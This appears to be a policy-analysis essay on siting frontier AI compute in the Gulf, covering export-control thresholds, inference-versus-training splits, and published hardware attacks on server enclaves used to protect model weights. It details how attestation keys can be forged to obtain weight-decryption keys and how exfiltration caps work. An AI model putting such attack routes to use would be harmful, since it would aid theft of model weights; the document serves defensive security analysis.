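It is hard to tell from outside what a chip is computing and much easier to count chips, so the Diffusion Rule backed its training ban with limits on how much computing power could go abroad. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have put up to 500,000 outside the allied countries, with no more than 140,000 (7% of its total) in any single non-allied country, such as the UAE.

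Companies based in countries like the UAE had fixed ceilings instead. For a company with approved status, Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* lists ceilings of 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Outside the approval system, a country could install roughly 50,000, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

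The percentage limits counted only chips that a company owned. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing, and G42 probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, so G42's ceiling would have applied. The campus's first 200 megawatts, at about 253,000 H100-equivalents, would have fit just under the 2026 ceiling. The full gigawatt would have been more than six times the 2027 ceiling.

Three days after BIS abandoned the rule, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered their own thresholds for the Gulf deals:

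- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk, if the main aim is to keep frontier development in the United States.
- More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers.
- More than a million by 2027, all to one company, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

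They accept that even the lowest band would allow some worrying uses, such as nuclear weapons modeling, but think a tighter limit would be impractical because so many people can already rent that much computing remotely. They would also rather see the chips go to several competing companies, because a state that wanted to pool the chips to train one huge model would then have to nationalize and combine separate data centers, which would be difficult.

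The 35,000 chips that the US approved for G42 in November 2025 come to around 100,000 H100-equivalents, at the edge of the manageable range. The full gigawatt would be about double the highest threshold.

These numbers quickly became outdated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The 400,000 threshold was about equal to OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the start of 2025 and less than a quarter of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's totals cover many sites and include inference, so they are not directly comparable with one training cluster.

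A percentage limit adjusts automatically as the industry grows, which suits a government that wants to stay ahead. It works much less well for a government that fears a particular dangerous capability, because a cluster big enough to train last year's best model will still be big enough next year.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that the limits would create a worldwide shortage of computing by government order. The Commerce Department has since promised not to bring the rule back, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports. G42 has been free to buy millions of chips since July 2026, as Just Security points out, so chip limits no longer help keep training out of the UAE. BIS could still write a chip limit into Humain's licenses.

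### Inference that builds the next model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. Generating the attempts is inference, so it can run on the same kind of servers that handle customer requests.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO-2* that generating the attempts also takes most of the time. They built a system that keeps the learning on a small central cluster and generates the attempts on cheaper machines over long-distance connections. They tested it on fairly small models, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The remote machines did not need the latest weights. With an 8-billion-weight model, training stayed stable when the attempts came from a version up to six steps old, but broke down at eleven.

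The developer of Composer 2 did something similar with a model of about a trillion weights. Fireworks AI, an outside company, ran the inference for the model's reinforcement learning in clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the developer uploaded the changes to the weights, compressed to a few gigabytes, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The clusters needed no direct connection to the training site, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, so one of them could have been in Abu Dhabi.

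A theft from such a cluster would be worse than one from an ordinary inference site, because the thief would get an almost current copy of an unreleased model. The Diffusion Rule's ban on training "in part" might have covered this work, but the annex does not specify whether generating attempts counts as training or inference.

Automated research raises the same problem. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model to write code, plan experiments and analyze the results, and the GPUs running those copies do only inference. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) groups "inference for research" with training, as part of developing frontier models. This grouping seems right, because both expose the developer's unreleased work.

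The table compares the main kinds of work.

| Work | What a thief could get | Needs to be near users? | Fits in one protected server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Unfinished weights, code, data, methods | No | No |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Nearly current weights of an unreleased model | No | Yes, if the model fits in memory |
| Automated AI research | Unreleased weights, research code and results | No | The model may; large experiments do not |
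| Serving customers | Weights of a released model | Sometimes | Yes, if the model fits in memory |

Sending only inference on released models abroad would keep unreleased models in the United States. But the weights of a released frontier model may still be the most valuable file its developer has, and a copy stolen in Abu Dhabi would be as useful as one stolen in Virginia. The split would reduce what a thief in the Gulf could take, but the enclave would still have to protect the released models.

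A developer could reduce the loss further by waiting before it sends a model abroad. If a stolen copy would be useful for a year after the model's release, a six-month delay would halve the thief's benefit. Gulf customers who had paid for frontier AI would presumably object to the delay.

### Could attestation prove that a cluster only does inference?

Confidential computing could partly enforce this split on a single server. An inspector could approve only programs with no training functions, which would rule out ordinary training there. It would not rule out reinforcement learning in which the server generates attempts and the model is trained on them elsewhere. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference program, Atlas, that both serves paying customers and generates attempts for reinforcement learning. The program's fingerprint would be the same for both uses,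 so checking it would not distinguish them.

The key service could provide a better clue, because reinforcement learning needs fresh weights every few steps, while a model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. If the approved program could load new weights only with a new key from the United States, the log of key releases would show how often the model changed. Reinforcement learning of the Composer 2 kind would be obvious from the log, but a research project that used one unchanged model would not.

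The government also has a simpler way to check an American developer. The attempts have to go back to a learning cluster, which under the compromise would be in the United States, where the government can demand the company's records.

The host state is a harder case because the GPUs that serve a model can also train one. The full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have more computing power than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. If the Emirati government seized the campus, it could restart the machines with the protection off and train its own model. American-held keys would stop the government from reloading the American model, but not from using the chips. The government would still need skilled people, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many of the countries seeking chips are short of them.

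One precaution would be to build the site with slow connections between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites earlier work on network equipment that enforces such limits. Slow connections would badly hamper a large training run, but they would barely affect a reinforcement learning site that downloads a few gigabytes per step. A state that had seized the building could also rewire it to make the connections faster.

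Other proposals try to infer what a cluster is doing from how it behaves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies can probably already tell large-scale training from inference using data they have. In Abu Dhabi, G42 would hold that data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that operators match their chips' activity to an approved signature, such as that of a particular model running on 128 H100s. But it says a model answering questions about sports would probably look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. A signature therefore could not distinguish customer service from research.

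Measuring electricity from outside is even less effective. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that a power meter, the operator's declarations and re-runs of the declared work rule out very little hidden computing unless there are also sensors on site. One reason is that hidden work might use arithmetic that needs less energy. The least energy-intensive kind considered takes about 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while realistic AI work takes at least 2.5. The same unexplained energy could therefore power about five times as many hidden operations.

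*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all traffic between a data center and the outside world so inspectors can check it against the work the operator declared. This would suit a site where neither government trusts the other's chips, but it remains a proposal and does not settle which work to allow.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines. These are mostly one researcher's judgments (a second person re-rated seven of the twenty for readiness), though they fit the evidence above. Attestation could help show that a cooperative American tenant is keeping to the split, but it could not show that the whole campus is.

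### Dangers that enclaves leave in place

The Brookings paper, published in August 2026, asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It does not answer that question yet because it is the first in a nine-month series. Google.org funds the project, and Google has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Besides theft and sabotage, Brookings lists three dangers: foreign governments' legal powers over the site, growing dependence on the host, and physical attack. An enclave may limit what a host can learn through a legal order, but it does nothing about dependence or physical attack.

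Physical attack is a real risk for data centers in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in retaliation for a joint US-Israeli campaign. Two facilities in the UAE were hit directly, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a nearby strike. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that water from fire suppression added to the damage. In April, a second group of AWS data centers in Bahrain failed, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, some by restoring backups.

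Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Just Security.

Encryption cannot keep a data center running after a missile hits it, but it would help protect the model weights from anyone who salvaged the servers. A server that loses power soon loses the decrypted weights in its memory, and its drives would hold only an encrypted file.

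The strikes also strengthen the case for the split. A developer that lost an inference site would still have the weights at home, and could serve its customers from elsewhere if it had enough chips. Losing its main training cluster could delay its next model for a long time. Brookings warns that such clusters are slow and costly to replace, and that concentrating them abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have helped here too, by capping the share of its computing that a company could lose to a war in one country.

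### The case for building abroad

The best argument for Gulf data centers is that the United States may not be able to build enough at home. Fist reports in a paper for rebuilding.tech that developers withdraw more than 70% of the energy projects waiting to connect to the American grid because the waits are too long. A new transmission line takes ten years on average. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is reportedly sold out until after 2030. Local opposition is growing, and some counties have suspended new data centers. The Gulf states have cheap energy, few permitting obstacles and sovereign wealth funds willing to pay for the buildings.

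The Gulf states' lead in connecting data centers was small even before the war. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center takes an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. It then assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and a yearly war-insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States.

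Being close to users is a reason to send inference abroad, but not training. Brookings notes that serving a model near its users makes it respond faster and saves bandwidth. The gain in speed is modest for many uses. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, so a signal through optical fiber needs at least a tenth of a second for the round trip. That delay matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all when a model takes a minute to answer.

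Market share may matter more. The Center for Data Innovation's *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* (2025) argues that American infrastructure abroad would help American models win foreign users who might otherwise choose Chinese models, and would keep access to American models from depending on infrastructure that others control. A data center owned by G42 only partly meets the second aim.

Sending inference abroad would also leave more American power for training. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used roughly half its computing that year to serve customers. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could take over about a fifth of that work using only models OpenAI has already released.

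## What do the known physical-access attacks show?

In a physical-access attack, the attacker can open, probe or modify the server, as the host of a Gulf data center could. Since 2024, university researchers have published several such attacks on server enclaves, using equipment costing from under $10 to just under $1,000. The most important one for the Gulf is TEE.fail, made public in October 2025. TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, then used it to pass Nvidia's checks while running GPU work without protection. Nobody has publicly shown the theft of a frontier model from a working data center.

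### Why the memory is the weak point

The best-known attacks all target the server's main memory. The encryption engine and keys are inside the processor chip, but the memory is on separate modules in slots on the motherboard. Anyone who opens the server can reach the wiring between them. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to the modules, so someone monitoring the wiring sees only ciphertext.

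However, this encryption is weaker on servers than it was on PCs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's enclaves for PCs covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, the server version dropped the safeguards against altered or replayed data. It also uses deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Attackers have exploited both changes, some by tampering with memory and others by watching for repeated ciphertexts.

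### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. In BadRAM (2024), researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham altered that information. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the altered module as reporting twice its real capacity, so that two different addresses lead to the same memory. The processor protects only one of those addresses, and a malicious host can access an enclave's memory through the other.

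According to SecurityWeek, this attack fully compromised the attestation feature of SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential virtual machine technology. The equipment cost under $10, according to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about the attack. Brief access to the memory modules was enough, according to the doctoral thesis of Wilke (2025), one of the researchers. Intel's TDX resisted the attack because trusted firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. The server version of SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, also resisted it.

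AMD released firmware fixes the same year. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's processors now make a similar check at startup and report it in the attestation. A key service can therefore refuse to release keys to any AMD machine that has skipped the check.

An attacker does not always have to open the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists attackers who have deep control of the system's software and a memory module that does not meet the standard, or who control the security of updates to the BIOS (the firmware that starts a computer). In August 2026, Birmingham researchers carried out a similar attack on Windows PCs using only software. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* explains that several consumer memory modules let software rewrite the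 information about their size. The attack targeted Windows' own defenses rather than server enclaves, but it shows that an attack that first required physical access can later become possible remotely.

Battering RAM, published in September 2025 by some of the same researchers, got around the startup check. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. It redirects memory addresses only after the server has started, so the check finds nothing wrong. KU Leuven says the board costs under 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. The university says an attacker might reach the motherboard through, for example, data center maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

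The attack worked on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. On Intel machines, it broke SGX but not TDX, the technology an Intel server running a model in Abu Dhabi would use. For a few weeks, one could therefore argue that newer servers were safe from cheap interposers.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also used an interposer, but a passive one. It broke SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, again with DDR4 memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their plaintext values. This works for data that can take only a few values. The same researchers then extended the method to DDR5, the current generation of memory, and called the result TEE.fail.

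An attacker can use the dictionary of ciphertexts to recover a signing key. A signing program repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, in an order that depends on its secret key. Someone watching the memory can't read the entries but can recognize each one by its ciphertext, and can work out the key from the order of the lookups. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signature.

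Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built a device that does this for under $1,000, using secondhand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring instruments. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and on AMD servers with Zen 5 processors. The device can monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server with TDX has at least 16, so the attacker must also control the operating system to steer the secret data into the monitored channel. That is a real obstacle for an outsider, but the company that runs the server already has this control.

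The attack takes three minutes, according to an account quoted by the security expert Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, though that presumably excludes preparation. The low price makes little difference to a state, which could have afforded the $170,000. It matters more for rogue employees, because one technician could now pay for the equipment.

On Intel servers, the researchers obtained the key that Intel certifies for each machine as the basis of its attestations. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a remote verifier would have found no problem.

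The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report taking AMD's own attestation key. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone monitoring signals on the wires.

Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the attestation key would not be enough. In an attack on Secret, a blockchain network, they read a private key from an SGX enclave and used it to get the master key that protects the whole network's data. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave holds a temporary private key for receiving the key to the model weights. Chuang and colleagues did not test that design, but someone monitoring the memory bus might be able to attack this key too.

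### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked secret

A thief who gets the memory encryption key of one protected virtual machine in Abu Dhabi can, at most, read what that machine holds until it shuts down. With an attestation key, the thief can repeatedly impersonate a protected machine to anyone who trusts the processor the key came from.

A thief with the attestation key could send the American key service a false report about an ordinary server. The report would need the fingerprint of the approved program, which isn't secret because the program is public. It would also include a public key for encrypting the service's reply, and the thief could supply their own. The service would find a valid signature and send the data key. The host operator, who already has the encrypted weights in storage, could then decrypt them on an unprotected machine.

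Keeping the keys in the United States would not prevent this, because the American service would itself send the key. Its log would show what looked like a normal server startup. If the same data key protected the copies on a thousand servers, one false report would be enough to decrypt the model.

The thief might not need to touch the servers that run the model. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted secrets from AMD processors by disturbing their power supply. AMD played the result down because it required physical access to a server. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, one of the researchers, Robert Buhren, replied that an attacker could use any EPYC processor (AMD's server line), not just the one running the victim's software. If the same holds for a key service that accepts any genuine Intel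 processor, the thief could buy a server and work on it in a laboratory for months, and guards and cameras around the American tenant's racks would not prevent the attack.

Attestation also depends on a sound digital signature scheme. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so any effect on attestation is unknown.

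### What happened to Nvidia's GPUs

None of these researchers reported taking a signing key from an Nvidia GPU or reading its memory. Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's attestation by compromising the Intel processor next to the GPU.

The verifier checks the GPU's report alongside the processor's, but the GPU's report is evidence only that a genuine, protected GPU exists somewhere. The verifier relies on the protected virtual machine to ensure that this GPU is doing the work, so if the virtual machine is fake, nothing ensures it. Chuang and colleagues took a real GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own.

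TEE.fail demonstrates the attack on two applications built with dstack, a software kit from Phala Network. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. The account that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections of all three chip makers. That describes the outcome fairly, but the flaw lies in how the processors encrypt memory.

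Which chip was at fault makes little difference to the security of model weights, because the virtual machine handles the decrypted weights before any GPU does. Anyone who controls a fake virtual machine can therefore read them. OpenAI's 2024 idea of keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the GPU would avoid exposing them in the virtual machine.

The GPU may also be vulnerable, because the weights are unencrypted in its memory and only access controls keep other software from reading them, according to *CloakLM* (2026). Encrypting them there would slow every step of the model's work. The cheap interposers would not fit this memory, because it is packaged with the GPU instead of on a module in a slot. A state laboratory might find another way to probe it, but would have to keep the power on.

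Servers with several GPUs have a further gap in the network that connects the GPUs. On the B300 system described in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host manages this network. The tenant can check that the network is healthy, but cannot yet get attestation evidence about its management software, settings or routing tables. Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, so a dishonest host would not automatically see the weights. Nobody appears to have turned this gap into an attack.

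### Software attacks on the same hardware in 2026

A host with physical access to the machine can also use any software attack. In 2026, researchers published two serious ones against AMD processors.

*Fabricked* (2026), by Benedict Schlüter, Christoph Wech and Shweta Shinde, describes an attack that uses the network inside AMD processors that carries data to and from memory. AMD lets motherboard makers configure much of this network, and a malicious host can misconfigure it during startup to undermine the security processor, the small separate processor that enforces the protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack works every time and gives the host full access to a protected machine's memory. The host can also forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin report that AMD has since issued updates against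 this group of attacks.

Shen and Qin's own attack does more lasting damage, but only to an older chip, EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Each Milan chip derives its signing key from a permanent secret by repeated hashing. The key depends on the firmware version, and the hashing cannot be reversed, so someone who breaks old firmware should not be able to sign as if the chip had new firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the permanent secret using only software. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version, so updating the firmware does not make that chip's reports trustworthy again.

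AMD replied in April 2026 that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so the practical defense is for a key service to reject every Milan processor. A service that still accepted Milan processors would be at risk even if the Abu Dhabi campus had none, because an attacker could use a Milan server located anywhere.

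Intel had software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which would have let a host fully compromise a protected virtual machine. Intel fixed all five and then began a process that lets remote parties check whether a machine has the updates. The key service can then withhold the key until the operator installs the fix, as intended, but no such update exists for TEE.fail.

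| Attack | Hardware | Access and equipment | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD servers | Brief access to a memory module; under $10 | Forged attestations | Firmware fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Access to the motherboard; under €50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap (2025) | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Listening device on the memory bus | Broke SGX | Out of scope |
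| TEE.fail (2025) | 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | One memory slot and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; application keys on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD EPYC | Software only | Full memory access, forged attestations | Updates |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Permanent secret behind attestations | AMD saw no need to act |

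### What the vendors exclude

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points out that Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. The companies promise protection from the host's software, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. AMD gives this exclusion as its reason for not planning fixes for Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In its notice on TEE.fail, Intel keeps its existing position that physical attacks are out of scope.

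Asad and colleagues, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, acknowledge that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software on it. Under AMD's security model, that company is not trusted when it runs the software, but is trusted not to attack the chips. They argue that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks from the model.

That position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large American cloud company, which would risk its whole business by probing a customer's machine. In Abu Dhabi, the developer would have to trust G42 and the state behind it in the same way, although the host state is one of the attackers the proposed condition is meant to stop. Researchers who build on the hardware often make the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about large AI models, excludes attacks that use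 memory interposers or physically swap GPUs.

AMD has sometimes gone further than its guarantee requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes another attack requiring physical access, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD considers the attack outside its security model, but in November 2025 it began releasing fixes for server chips from Milan to the EPYC 9005 series, which includes the Zen 5 generation.

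### Which fixes need new hardware

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. The researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The obvious fix is encryption that never produces the same ciphertext twice, but they say that using it for a terabyte of memory still needs research. An operator could not add it to servers already installed.

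Intel offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, so it should not stop a device that only reads data.

To work around these attacks, some blockchain networks are trying to verify that a processor sits in a known cloud facility and not in an attacker's home. This does little for a Gulf deployment, because it would only confirm that the processor is in the building where the host can reach it.

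The other workaround is to have the key service accept only an approved list of processors, those installed for the American tenant. A key taken from a server bought elsewhere would then be useless. The operator would have to attack a processor on the list, which would presumably mean shutting down one of the tenant's servers to install the device. That would be riskier than working in a private laboratory, but the operator employs the people who open the servers for repairs.

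### What nobody has shown

TEE.fail demonstrated attacks on blockchain services and small AI applications. It did not test them against a developer watching for unusual key requests, or against the checks of a key service guarding a frontier model. It also did not copy a large model through the memory bus, and its method would be poorly suited to that because it recognizes repeated values on one memory channel. A thief would try to steal the keys instead, and with the right key the size of the model would hardly matter.

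The results also may not apply to all the machines that the Gulf companies are buying. Intel's notice covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, so a Blackwell server with one of these is exposed to the attack. But Humain's GB300s use Nvidia's Grace processor, which none of these researchers reported testing. Grace might resist such attacks or have flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

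The lack of any known theft is only weak evidence that states have not broken into enclaves. Academic researchers warn vendors about their attacks and then publish them, but an intelligence service capable of the same attacks would have strong reason to keep them secret.

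## Does the requirement give assurance, or only raise an attacker's costs?

Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not promise that their enclaves will stop someone who can open the server. The requirement would still come fairly close to real assurance against remote intruders and lone employees, but it would only make theft by the host state harder, and on its own probably not by much. Other measures could make theft by the host far more likely to be detected, but the strongest of them would turn part of the campus into an American facility on Emirati land.

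### The two positions

The first argument for the requirement is that, without confidential computing, anyone who can give orders to a server's administrator can get a copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their design that an attacker controls every machine around the model. They were thinking of hackers and disloyal insiders, but Jang argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a developer would need the same design wherever a state's intelligence services might compel local staff to cooperate. Gekker and colleagues add that defenses around the edge of a network cannot protect the weights while a server is using them.

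Advocates can also argue that the requirement might deter the host government. With enclaves in place, an Emirati official could no longer get a model by telling an administrator to copy it. Someone would have to recruit hardware specialists, attack a processor, forge an attestation report and send it to an American service that keeps a log. A state might be unwilling to plan such an operation against its main technology supplier, even if it would have copied an unprotected model. Everyone who joined the operation could also expose it.

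Critics reply that the requirement fails against the party it is aimed at. Schneier rejects the defense that the recent attacks need physical access, because "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, as telling anyone who expected private computing in untrusted data centers that "these attacks should change your mind". Gekker and colleagues, who favor the technology, concede that today's enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. The best deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the model's weights.

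This objection also has a political version, in which officials could cite the enclaves as a reason to approve a deal they would have refused if the models had to run on ordinary servers.

Whether the condition could do harm in this way depends on which model the developer would send without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model on ordinary servers in Abu Dhabi has a 7% chance of being stolen each year, that its theft would do 100 units of damage, and that enclaves cut the chance to 3%. If the developer would send the same model either way, the condition cuts the risk by more than half. But if the condition leads Washington to allow a model whose theft would do three times the damage, the expected damage rises from 7 units a year to 9.

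The political objection is now somewhat weaker for the UAE, because after the 2026 rule changes a developer can probably send its best model there with or without enclaves. It is stronger for Saudi Arabia, where BIS still licenses shipments to Humain and might treat enclaves as a reason to approve them.

### Why the price of the equipment is a poor measure

The TEE.fail attack needs less than $1,000 of equipment, but enclaves are harder to break than that price suggests. The attacker also needs people who understand memory hardware, weeks or months to practice, and a server that nobody else is watching. If five engineers at $300,000 a year each spent a year on the project, their pay would total $1.5 million.

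That is still less than 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars that IAPS says go into a frontier model's weights, so money would not stop a state in either case. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights warns against judging an attack by its total cost, because states build their capabilities once and reuse them, so each further operation costs much less than the first. For example, a team that extracted an attestation key in Abu Dhabi could use it again on the developer's next model, until someone noticed and revoked the key.

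The most demanding defenders plan for far larger attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Much of that money would presumably go toward reaching the machines. The Emirati state has far fewer specialists than the United States or China, but it would probably need to spend less on access because its largest AI company already runs the building.

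The main remaining deterrent for a host state is the risk of exposure. RAND's interviews suggest this risk may be lower than advocates hope. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

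### One attacker at a time

The requirement hinders **a remote intruder** most. A hacker who steals an administrator's password can no longer read the weights from memory and has to find a software flaw in the enclave. Researchers keep finding such flaws, but vendors can usually fix them. The intruder may instead target the unencrypted copy in the United States. RAND makes the general point that strong security against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and lists less secure copies of the data as a common way in.

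**An administrator acting alone** normally controls the operating system but has no device on the memory bus, and TEE.fail requires both.

A technician has the opposite problem, with access to the hardware but not the operating system. The two could work together, but each would have to trust the other to keep a serious crime secret. Or one of them could extract a key from a server bought elsewhere, if the American service would accept that key. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, and the enclave does not stop an administrator from making one.

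The host operator has everything it needs to steal a model except the key. But a company that stole one for commercial reasons would risk its chip supply for a model it could not openly sell. It would also have to hide the theft from most of its staff, its American tenant and, in G42's case, Microsoft's representative on its board.

**The host state** can remove most of those obstacles. It can order employees to help and keep quiet, and send the work to a laboratory far from the data center. The enclave means that this attacker needs an engineering project to get the weights, where an order to an administrator would otherwise be enough. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. It says organizations will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A defense that would stop Emirati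 hackers from breaking into a data center in Virginia might therefore fail against the same people in Abu Dhabi.

**A third country's intelligence service**, such as China's, starts as a remote intruder, for whom the enclave is a serious obstacle. If the service recruits an employee, it can supply the skill and equipment that person lacks. If it tampers with a server before delivery, attestation may not help, because attestation covers firmware and software and would not reveal a passive listening device fitted to the memory.

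### How long would it take to get the weights out?

The size of a frontier model helps the defender. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights, and IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because it is hard to move so much data in secret. Sending a terabyte out over a link limited to 10 megabits a second would take about nine days. At 100 kilobits a second, it would take about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to raise a developer's security from SL3 to SL4 by stretching a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

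Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. RAND's example for SL4 is stricter than either of the links above. All connections out of the protected area could together carry at most about 5% of the weights' size in a year. For a terabyte of weights, that is roughly 13 kilobits a second.

It is hard to serve customers under a limit like that. One busy eight-GPU server of the kind Asad and Grunseid tested produces about 180 kilobits of text a second, 14 times RAND's example. A thousand such servers would need about 180 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in 12 hours. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 51 days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. RAND reports a "heated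 debate" among its experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use.

No limit on outgoing data would stop a host that obtained the key, because the encrypted weights are already in its storage. The key would arrive as incoming data, in reply to a forged report, so the limit would not cover it. It is also typically only 256 bits long and would cross even the 100-kilobit link in under three milliseconds. Keeping the encrypted file inside the protected area would help only if the host had not copied it as it arrived.

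### Measures that would make theft harder to hide

A register of approved processors would close an attacker's easiest route, which is to attack a processor bought elsewhere. It could work because each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so a leaked key compromises only that processor's identity, as the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains.

The register would work better if the service also tracked outages. Fitting a listening device would probably mean switching the server off, so the service could withhold the key after any unexplained outage until someone had inspected the machine. This could become a burden for inspectors, who would have to examine nearly three servers a day if each of a thousand failed unexpectedly once a year.

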